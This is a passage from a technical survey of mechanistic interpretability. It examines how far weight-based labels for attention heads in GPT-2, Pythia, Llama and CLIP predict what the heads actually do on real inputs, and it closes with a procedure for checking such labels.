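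They removed 75 heads to get this result, although only 31 heads in the model pass the 15% threshold for promoting capitals. The result is therefore weak evidence about any single head, and some of the 75 may contribute nothing.

The table compares Pythia 12B with the two Llama models. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after removing the labelled heads, followed in brackets by the accuracy after removing random heads.

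| Relation | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 → 0.00 (0.95) | 0.89 → 0.22 (0.91) | 0.84 → 0.29 (0.85) |
| Country to language | 1.00 → 0.08 (0.96) | 0.98 → 0.49 (0.99) | 0.96 → 0.90 (0.96) |
| Name copying | 1.00 → 0.24 (1.00) | 1.00 → 0.13 (1.00) | 0.99 → 0.05 (1.00) |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 → 0.34 (0.87) | 1.00 → 0.02 (1.00) | 1.00 → 0.92 (1.00) |
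| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 → 0.46 (0.86) | 0.98 → 0.98 (0.99) | 0.98 → 0.98 (0.98) |

The drops in the Llama models are often smaller, and sometimes there is none. For pronouns in Llama 3.1 8B, the static scores correlate well with the live ones (0.89 with forced attention and 0.79 with normal attention), yet removing all 35 heads with a score above zero made no difference. For English-to-Spanish translation, the correlations are 0.82 and 0.81, but accuracy rose from 0.94 to 0.97 after Elhelo and Geva removed 54 heads.

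A label can correctly predict which words a head promotes in one prompt and still be a poor guide to what the model's answer depends on in another. Other heads or the MLPs may supply the answer, or the labelled heads may write very little at the last position. The pronoun prompt also begins with worked examples that contain "she", "he", "they" and "it", so the model could have copied its answer from them.

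The controls have limits too. Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks for which fewer than 15% of the removed heads also had the control task's label, and only two tasks met that condition for capitals in Pythia 12B. Even so, removing the heads for comparatives lowered accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63, so those heads do more than their label suggests. The random heads are a fairly weak comparison, because they were drawn from the rest of the model without matching their layers or the size of their outputs. If many were inactive, removing them would do little harm. A fairer comparison would remove heads whose outputs are just as large but which have other labels.

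### Heads missing from known circuits

Some heads have matching weights but don't appear in the circuits that earlier researchers traced. The main text of the MAPS paper reports 25 such heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium. For GPT-2 small, the appendix lists only 21, the extra name copiers mentioned earlier. The 46 in GPT-2 medium are 31 name copiers and 15 capital heads, in addition to those that Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found in a circuit study.

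Either the circuit studies missed these heads, or the heads were inactive on the tasks those studies used. Elhelo and Geva looked more closely at the GPT-2 small heads that Wang and colleagues had not classified. When they forced attention onto the name, the heads' static and live copying scores had a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that these heads do copy names when they attend to them.

Whether a head attends to a name depends on the prompt. Head 11 in layer 8 has a static score of 0.88. Its live score is only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name, but rises to 0.92 when the name follows two examples of copying, "John->John; Donna-> Donna". The weight-based label was correct, since the head can copy names, but someone who had tested it only on the document prompt could have missed this.

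This is consistent with the extra heads being dormant because of routing, but it doesn't establish what they did in the original circuits. Elhelo and Geva don't report live scores on the sentences that Wang and colleagues used. Some heads could have been copying names there too weakly to be noticed, or alongside other heads that made them redundant. Measuring how much each head writes towards the correct name on those sentences would help distinguish these cases.

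In the comparison for GPT-2 medium, MAPS also labelled every mover head (a head that copies words from earlier in the text). This result depends on which heads Elhelo and Geva chose to compare. They left out five heads that are labelled as movers in a figure in the circuit study, because they could find no explanation for the label.

### Editing single directions in CLIP

Gentile and colleagues edited CLIP's singular values. This can test a label for one of a head's write directions, which removing the whole head can't do. A write coefficient is proportional to its singular value, so setting σ_k to zero removes one write on every image and leaves the head's other directions unchanged. The edit has no effect if that direction is dormant on the test images. If removing a set of directions changes the results, at least one of them must have been active.

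In the Waterbirds dataset, image backgrounds mislead the vision model. A language model picked out the directions whose labels described backgrounds, and the singular values of those directions were then set to zero.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group of images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values set to zero | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads that TextSpan linked to backgrounds removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
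| Directions that SITH linked to backgrounds removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This result clearly supports the labels as a group. The random edits made the model slightly worse, so deleting directions doesn't help by itself. SITH also did a little better than TextSpan.

The other edits had much smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues removed directions with labels about nudity and violence so that CLIP would return safe images and captions even for unsafe queries. Success rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. They also strengthened directions with labels related to a classification task and weakened the rest. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets, while random rescaling lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

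Small effects like these are hard to interpret without the write coefficients. The head may write very little along a correctly labelled direction on the test images, and doubling a coefficient of 0.01 only makes it 0.02. The labels may also be wrong, or other parts of the model may carry the same information.

Gentile and colleagues compared the labels with real images. For each direction, they found the images in Conceptual 12M whose representations at that layer were most similar to it, and had a vision-language model rate how well the images fitted the label. The ratings were high in all four layers, especially the last. But a layer's representation contains what every earlier component has written, so an image could match the "red" direction because other heads or MLPs wrote red, even if this head did not. The test supports the label's meaning but does not show that the head writes the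 concept on those images.

### From a link in the weights to a function

Weights can also suggest which heads work together. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such links in GPT-2 small with the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

```
CS(W_1, W_2) = ||W_1 W_2|| / (||W_1|| × ||W_2||)
```

W_1 is the value-output matrix of an earlier head, and W_2 is the query-key or value-output matrix of a later one. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads the directions the earlier head writes.

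They started with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced for sentences where one of two names appears twice. In this circuit, inhibition heads make a mover head attend less to the repeated name, so it copies the other name. The composition scores of whole matrices were too noisy to reveal these links, and heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

The links became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues replaced W_1 with one read and write pair at a time. In head 6 of layer 8, one of the 64 pairs scored five standard deviations above the average. This way, they recovered a large part of the known circuit without running the model. But they started from a head they already knew was in the circuit and judged by eye how well the known heads stood out.

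To check the links in the running model, they measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring pair from a single inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though it had little effect in one of the four heads. When they kept only one pair in each head, the pairs with the highest composition scores preserved a difference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. The pairs with the largest singular values preserved only 0.04. The weight analysis identified the important pairs only when it took the later head into account.

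Merullo and colleagues then searched for heads outside the known circuit that had strong links to the mover head. One was head 3 in layer 8. They could not determine its function from the weights, so they ran the model on web text and found that the head often attends to words that could plausibly come next. They then tested the head on 84 pairs of short texts. In "I see the pork. I am eating", it attended to "pork" much more than when the last word was "drinking".

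This suggested that the head directs the mover head's attention to relevant words. To test this, they added the linked write direction, multiplied by −1,000, to the residual stream and checked whether the mover head attended more to the word that head 3 had picked out. Its attention to that word rose slightly on average, but the results varied between examples. One possible reason is that head 3 attends to the last word of a phrase such as "the corridor", while a head that copies the phrase would have to start with "the". The weight analysis had guided the work, but the head's function was still a hypothesis after several live experiments.

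Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, made a live check part of the labelling method. Their method, WeightLens, labels the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with features that are each active on few inputs. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at a given token is

```
(activation of the earlier feature)
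  × (its write direction · the later feature's read direction)
```

The second factor depends only on the weights. The researchers compared strong weight-based links with graphs of the contributions on particular inputs. Many matched, but some didn't hold in every context. WeightLens therefore uses the weights only to propose tokens that might activate a feature, then runs the model on these tokens and keeps the ones that do.

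WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For the rest, no proposed token passed validation. The weights were not necessarily misleading in these cases, because many features respond to a context that no single token can supply. Descriptions based on recorded activations also tended to be poor for these features.

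Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared descriptions for about 250 features per layer. The WeightLens descriptions were generally clearer than the activation-based ones and better at predicting inputs that activate a feature, but worse at covering everything the feature responds to. Labels for heads would probably need a stricter check because a head, unlike a transcoder feature, has its own attention pattern and can fail to write a concept even when the right token is in the text.

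### Writing a concept without changing the answer

A head can also write a concept on real inputs but have little influence on the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, 2025) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B using activations alone. They prompted the models with examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, followed by a new item to answer. They presented the same task in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions.

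If a head encodes the concept "antonym", its outputs should be similar for all antonym prompts, whatever the format, and different from its outputs for other tasks. The researchers gave each head a concept score based on how well its outputs fitted this pattern. Separately, they measured each head's causal effect by inserting its average output from normal prompts into prompts with scrambled examples and checking how much more likely the correct answer became.

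Many heads with high concept scores had little causal effect. Opiełka and colleagues summed the average outputs of the three heads with the highest concept scores to form a "concept vector", and compared it with a "function vector" made in the same way from the heads with the largest causal effects (20 in the 8B model and 100 in the 70B model). When they added each vector to the model's state on prompts without examples, function vectors gave about 50% accuracy in the 8B model and 58% in the 70B model, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors.

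Concept vectors did have an effect when the prompt supplied more information. In one experiment, the examples alternated between antonyms and French translations, so either answer could be right. Adding the antonym concept vector made the antonym more likely. When both vectors came from French antonym prompts, the concept vector worked better than the function vector. The researchers think that function vectors also carry details of the task, such as its format, which the model needs to answer. The comparison isn't quite even, because they multiplied the concept vectors by ten and built them from far fewer heads.

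*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also found that the two kinds of vector come from different heads, and that concept vectors contain more information about the concept and less about the format. In the earlier study, concept vectors sometimes represented the right concept even when the model gave the wrong answer.

The size of a head's output may explain part of this gap. The concept score is a rank correlation between similarities, so it would stay the same if all of a head's outputs were a thousand times smaller. Some heads with high concept scores may produce outputs too small to affect the answer. Others may write the concept strongly, but in a form that later layers don't use for that prompt.

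## Why weight-based maps overstate specialisation, and how real inputs correct them

A weight-based map gives each head a short label, such as "colours" or "country to capital". The tests so far suggest that many of these labels correctly describe what a head can write. But the labels tend to overstate how specialised heads are when we read them as descriptions of what heads do.

### How a map comes to look too tidy

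A static map can't leave out the directions a head never uses. SITH labels all 64 write directions of a CLIP head and gives each the same space in the list, whether the head uses it on every image or never. *Weights Read and Write Features* explains more generally that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which pieces the model uses. If a head's five strongest directions all concern colour, the head looks specialised in colour on the map, even if it writes something else on most photographs.

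Thresholds add to the problem. The 15% cut-off in MAPS, for example, gives a weak tendency and a near-perfect mapping the same name.

The language model that writes the labels is a third source of overstatement, because it may find patterns where human readers see none, as GPT-4o did. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how many such descriptions still hold on new text. They studied single weights in MLPs, not heads, but the risk is the same.

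They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read the most affected passages and wrote 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that is true or false for every token (for example, "the token is 'import' or 'from'"). To score a function f, they switched the weight back on only where f was true:

```
recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where f is true − normal loss)
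               / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)
```

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight on only where f is false. A description passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25 and f is true for no more than half of all tokens. Suppose the normal loss is 2.340 and removing the weight raises it to 2.350. If the loss is 2.341 with the weight on only where f is true, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.348 with the weight on only where f is false, the inverse score is 0.2. The description then passes, provided f is true for no more than half of all tokens.

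They kept the best of the 100 candidates and tested it again on text that had not been used to write or choose it. Two of the four models are weight-sparse, meaning training forced about 98% or 99% of their weights to zero.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed a stricter test on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
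| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, more than half of the apparent successes disappeared on the first new sample of text. The further fall to 0.4% is partly due to the stricter test, which also requires a weight's average score to be reliably above a baseline. But only about half of the variation in Pythia's scores reflected stable differences between weights, and the rest depended on the sample of text.

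Picking the best of 100 descriptions favours those that fit one sample by accident. A labeller that sees only a head's most striking word pairs can likewise produce a description that fits those pairs by accident. Weight-based labels could be tested by checking whether a description based on the 30 tokens that a head acts on most strongly also fits the next 30.

### One function, several heads

A map with one row per head also assumes that each function belongs to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a common function, attention to the previous token, in a four-layer model with six heads per layer. In layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero), head 1 is the obvious "previous-token head". It puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

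The method split the layer's query weights into learned parts, each of which can extend across all six heads. Removing one part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other part made almost no difference. Five of the six heads seem to attend to recent tokens at least weakly, and head 1 also attends to other things, including punctuation. The label "previous-token head" is therefore too narrow for head 1, and it hides what the other heads contribute.

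An analyst could try to repair the map by using the weights to link related heads, but the links depend on the measure. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared two measures on GPT-2 small. One is the composition score, which gives more influence to directions with large singular values. The other, the projection kernel, ignores singular values and measures how much two heads' subspaces (the sets of directions they can read or write) overlap:

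```
PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + ... + cos² θ_m
```

The angles θ compare the two subspaces one direction at a time, starting with the closest match. In GPT-2 small, m is 64, so PK ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (identical subspaces).

Across all pairs of heads, the two measures agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from selection, because the subset leaves out every pair that scores low on both. But a wiring diagram shows only the strongest links, and these differ substantially between the two measures.

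The projection kernel matches earlier findings better than the composition score does. In a two-layer model, it was high for both known links between previous-token heads and the main induction head, while the composition score was high for only one. This makes it a better guide to possible connections, but neither measure can show how often the model uses them.

### What word-based labels miss

Maps based on vocabulary also understate what some heads do. A head that tracks position, for example, can go unlabelled and seem to do nothing because the map has no terms for that function.

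Head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is one of the name movers in the circuit traced by Wang and colleagues, but that label describes only part of what it does. Ahmad and colleagues decomposed its query-key matrix. The 7th direction separates names from actions, with average scores of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words like "went" and "gave". The 28th picks out names and often gives the first mention a higher score (in one example, 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second). Both fit the label, but the direction with the largest singular value gives a very high score to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. All three directions affect where the head attends, so none of them would appear in a list of the words it can write.

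Labels based on live data can miss position too. Bushnaq and colleagues found two parts of the query weights in layer 1 that tend to activate just after the first token of a sequence. Their automated labeller, which worked from example texts, seems to have missed this. The functions that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed have a similar gap, since they can test for particular tokens near the current one but not whether a phrase refers to a person. A weight with a clear role of that kind would therefore count as uninterpretable.

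### The same head by three measures

Recording write coefficients shows which directions a head uses, but the analyst still has to decide how to add up the coefficients. The invented head with gains of 4 and 1 can serve as an example again, with its two write directions labelled concept 1 and concept 2. Suppose that 90% of forward passes are like case A, where the head attends to the sink. Another 2% are like case B, where it attends to a token that matches concept 1. The other 8% are like case C, where it attends to ordinary tokens, none of which matches concept 1 well.

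| Measure | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the squared singular values | 94% | 6% |
| Passes with a coefficient above 0.5 | 2% | 10% |
| Share of the average squared coefficient | 96% | 4% |

The first row uses only the weights: 16/(16 + 1) is 94%. The last row comes from

```
average squared c_1 = 0.90 × 0.198² + 0.02 × 10.8² + 0.08 × 0.006² = 2.37
average squared c_2 = 0.90 × 0.03²  + 0.10 × 0.93²                 = 0.087

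share of concept 1  = 2.37 / (2.37 + 0.087) = 96%
```

The static measure shows this head specialising in concept 1. On real inputs, the head hardly ever writes concept 1, and in four out of five passes where either coefficient exceeds 0.5, it writes only concept 2. Measured by size, concept 1 dominates again, because the few large writes in case B outweigh everything else once they are squared. Both answers from real inputs are correct, because frequency measures what the head usually writes and size measures what makes up most of its output.

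The static figure is close to the live figure for size only because of the mix of inputs. If case B made up 0.02% of passes instead of 2%, with case C making up the difference, concept 1's share of the average squared coefficient would fall to 40%, while its share of the squared singular values would stay at 94%.

The frequencies depend just as much on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, concept 1 would appear in 92% of passes, because its coefficient in case A is 0.198. With a threshold of 1, concept 2 would never appear. A result such as "active in 2% of passes" is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

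The size and frequency of a head's output do not show whether the rest of the model depends on it. Several recent methods try to account for this dependence by dividing up a model's weights according to how the model uses them on real inputs.

### Splitting weights by what the model needs

The most developed of these is adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues call VPD. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of a large text collection called the Pile. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each with its own read direction and write direction:

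```
W ≈ u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T + ... + u_C v_C^T
```

The sum can have any number of pieces, and their directions can be at any angle to each other, unlike in a singular value decomposition. An extra term holds whatever the sum doesn't reproduce, and training keeps that term small.

A second neural network learns to predict how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token. Its output is the causal importance g, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1:

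```
W'(i) = sum over c of  m_c(i) u_c v_c^T        with   g_c(i) ≤ m_c(i) ≤ 1
```

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay intact, while removing or weakening one with an importance of 0 should hardly change the model's predictions. Training penalises changes in the predictions, high importance values, and subcomponents that are important too often. The method therefore favours a division of the weights in which each token needs as few subcomponents as possible.

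The method is adversarial because it chooses some of the masks by using an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging combination, which random masks would seldom hit. Suppose that, on some input, one subcomponent writes 5 units along a direction and another writes −5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the result by 5. If a test removed all the supposedly unneeded parts together, both would appear unused. The adversarial search would find that removing only one does damage, so training pushes the method to mark both as important.

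This requirement also discourages VPD from splitting one broad component into several narrow ones that each cover a few contexts. Other decompositions can make such splits, and the model then looks more specialised than it is. VPD's output must stay correct when components marked as unimportant are switched back on, and switching on the extra narrow components would make it wrong. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas with transcoders it grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

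In the main decomposition, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them (2.1%). This gives a rough idea of how far a list of everything the weights can do exceeds what the model needs at any one token.

The 2.1% figure comes with a loss of accuracy. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71, and with only the subcomponents marked as important at each token, it was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. Altering the other subcomponents can also change the model's predictions. With 20 steps of adversarial search, the predictions diverged from the original by 0.83 (a KL divergence, where 0 means identical), and with 160 steps, by 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the number of subcomponents needed depends on how strong the adversarial search is.

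### Active without being needed

VPD records each subcomponent's causal importance and its activation. The activation measures how strongly the current input matches the subcomponent's read direction, and is the closest counterpart of a write coefficient. Causal importance and activation can differ a lot.

One query subcomponent in layer 1 activates strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is usually important only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". When the verb follows "she" or "they", the subcomponent tends to activate strongly but have no importance.

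This query subcomponent mainly matches two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds most strongly to "there". When neither is active, the query has nothing to match. An analyst who had recorded only activations would have labelled the query subcomponent "linking verbs", which is too broad a description of what it contributes.

Bushnaq and colleagues measure these partnerships in two ways. For a query subcomponent with read direction u_q and a key subcomponent with read direction u_k, the measures in a given head are

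```
static strength         = s × |u_q| × |u_k| × (v_q R v_k^T)
data-dependent strength = (x_i · u_q) × (x_j · u_k) × (v_q R v_k^T)
```

R is the rotation that RoPE applies for the distance between the two tokens. Both measures contain the same factor from the weights, but the static measure uses the lengths of the read directions, while the data-dependent measure uses their matches with the actual tokens. The data-dependent strengths, summed over all pairs of subcomponents, give the head's attention score before scaling.

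Even the static measure depends partly on activations. The factor s is +1 or −1, and its sign depends on whether the two matches are usually positive or negative where the subcomponents matter. The weights alone don't show this, so the researchers take the sign from recorded activations, which they admit is a slight cheat.

The heads' attention to punctuation shows why it is useful to have both measures. One key subcomponent responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and newlines, and is important at 16% of tokens. In nearly every head, it has a strong static link to the most frequently used query subcomponent, at distances that vary from head to head. A map of static strengths would show this link as a permanent feature of the layer. In a running model, the link contributes only when a suitable punctuation mark is at the right distance, and even then it competes with every other pair for the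 head's attention.

The "it" detector is less selective than its name implies. It often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and you could not have learned this from any list of its strongest weights.

### Comparing heads with and without data

If several heads attend to the previous token, are they doing the same job? That depends on whether they read the same information and write it to the same place. Bushnaq and colleagues compare what two heads read or write through their value-output matrices. For the read side, in the row-vector notation used so far, the formulas are

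```
M = W_VO W_VO^T

similarity(a, b) = <M_a, M_b> / ( ||M_a|| × ||M_b|| )
```

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the results. For the write side, M is W_VO^T W_VO. A similarity of 1 means the heads read the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 means they share none.

Two unrelated heads don't score 0, because both have to fit into the same residual stream. For random matrices, the expected similarity is about

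```
d_head / (d + d_head + 1) = 128 / (768 + 128 + 1) = 0.1427
```

A simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same figure, so a raw similarity of 0.14 in this model is not evidence of a shared function.

The raw measure weights each input direction by its gain, even if the activations never vary along it. The data-weighted version first scales each input direction by how much real activations vary along it. In a made-up example with three input directions, head a reads the first and second with equal gain, and head b reads the first and third.

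| Variation along direction 1 | Along directions 2 and 3 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (raw weights) | Not used | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |

The weights are the same in every row. On the first dataset, the two heads have almost nothing in common because its inputs hardly vary along the one direction the heads share, but on the second they are nearly interchangeable. The 0.1427 baseline doesn't apply to weighted similarities, so Bushnaq and colleagues simulate a separate baseline for each dataset by weighting random matrices in the same way.

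For the five heads involved in previous-token attention, the weighted similarities of what they read were close to this baseline or slightly below it, and those of what they write were close to it or slightly above. The raw value-output matrices also looked unrelated, except for those of heads 1 and 2, which were more similar than chance. The researchers call these effects very weak and conclude only tentatively that the heads attend to the same place but mostly carry different information from it. If so, the label "previous-token head" would describe where each head attends much better than what it contributes.

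### Three other ways to use data

*Weights Read and Write Features* questions whether VPD works on larger models. It proposes a different decomposition, ASPD, which learns features of the residual stream and weight components together. Each feature switches on one component at exactly the tokens where the feature is present. VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final predictions, while ASPD learns from the output of the matrix it is splitting, so its training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

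The study compared the two on one weight matrix in each of three models. It gave a language model five texts, four on which a component was active and one that belonged to another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

VPD scored near chance on the two larger models, which raises serious doubts about how widely it can currently be used. However, these scores come from the competing method's own experiments, which applied VPD to a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model. In the whole-model decomposition, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoders on a similar test, once subcomponents with very low importance were filtered out.

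ASPD also scores links between components by combining weights with use:

```
link(1, 2) = average of (amount written by 1, where 2 is on)
             × (write direction of 1 · read direction of 2)
```

The first factor removes links between components that are never active together, and the second could come from a static map. In GPT-2 small, these scores helped trace connections between heads in the circuit for repeated names. Deleting one pair of query and key components from an inhibition head greatly weakened the attention pattern the head is known for. Some components were still coarser than the mechanism they belong to, such as one for "token after a name" where the task requires "token after John".

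Ahmad and colleagues instead keep the ordinary singular directions and train the masks, or scaling factors, described earlier. The masks removed 91% of the directions for the repeated-name task, 95% for a task about predicting a later year, and 97% for gendered pronouns. The reduced model's top prediction matched the full model's in 77% of repeated-name prompts and 86% of pronoun prompts, but in only 33% of year prompts, where many answers can be right. Each direction also gets a single mask value for the whole task, so the method can't show that the model needs a direction at one token and not at the next.

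Researchers don't have to choose directions in the weight-sparse models used by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, because so few weights remain that each can be examined separately. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers in general, but its nine non-zero input weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so the label for the whole neuron was too broad. Even in this favourable setting, only 15% of the non-zero weights passed the strictest test, and the descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes.

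All four methods correct static maps by adding data, and all four depend on which data they add.

| Method | Pieces it works with | What counts as use | What it takes from its dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Learned subcomponents | Causal importance at each token | The pieces and their importance, from the Pile |
| ASPD (*Weights Read and Write Features*) | Learned components | A switch at each token | The pieces and their switches, from 2 billion tokens |
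| Learned masks (Ahmad and colleagues) | Singular directions | One mask value for each task | The mask values, from prompts for that task and altered copies |
| Single-weight descriptions (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim) | Non-zero weights | Effect of removal on the loss | The places where a weight matters, from text like the training data |

Analysis based on real inputs mainly misses rare functions. VPD counts a subcomponent as in use if its average importance exceeds one in a million, so it would not count one that the model needs completely but only at one token in two million. ASPD's main training objective doesn't require the components to add up to the original matrix, so they may leave out abilities that the training text never required. A mask for pronouns gives no information about years. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested their descriptions on new text of the same kind and leave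 open whether the descriptions would hold on other kinds.

### A procedure for checking a head's labels

An analyst doesn't need a new decomposition to avoid the worst overstatements. The following steps use only the weights and a set of recorded runs:

1. **List the write directions.** Decompose W_VO and label each direction, keeping its gain and a measure of how well the label fits. Check the label on words or images that played no part in writing it.
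2. **Record the coefficients on varied inputs.** Include several kinds of text, such as prose, code and other languages. For each direction, keep the average, the spread, the largest value and the share of positions above more than one threshold. A large average with almost no spread suggests a constant write, as in a head pinned to BOS.
3. **Force the attention.** Where a coefficient is low, recompute it with all the head's attention on the best-matching token. A large result points to routing. A small one points to content, and the next step is to find texts that the direction can read. A large forced value shows only what the head could write there, since the model may never attend that way.
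4. **Ablate.** Mean-ablate the coefficient, then zero-ablate it. Repeat this for all heads with the same label together, because one head may make up for another. As a control, remove writes of similar size with different labels.
5. **Report the inputs.** Give the sources, the number of independent sequences, the thresholds and the type of ablation. For a direction that stayed silent throughout a random sample, give the 3/n bound.

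For the invented head, the entry for concept 1 would start with a gain of 4 and a coefficient that exceeds 0.5 in 2% of passes and reaches 10.8. It would then show that the concept is dormant in 90% of passes because of routing and in 8% because of content. After that would come the ablation results and a description of the texts that produced these percentages.
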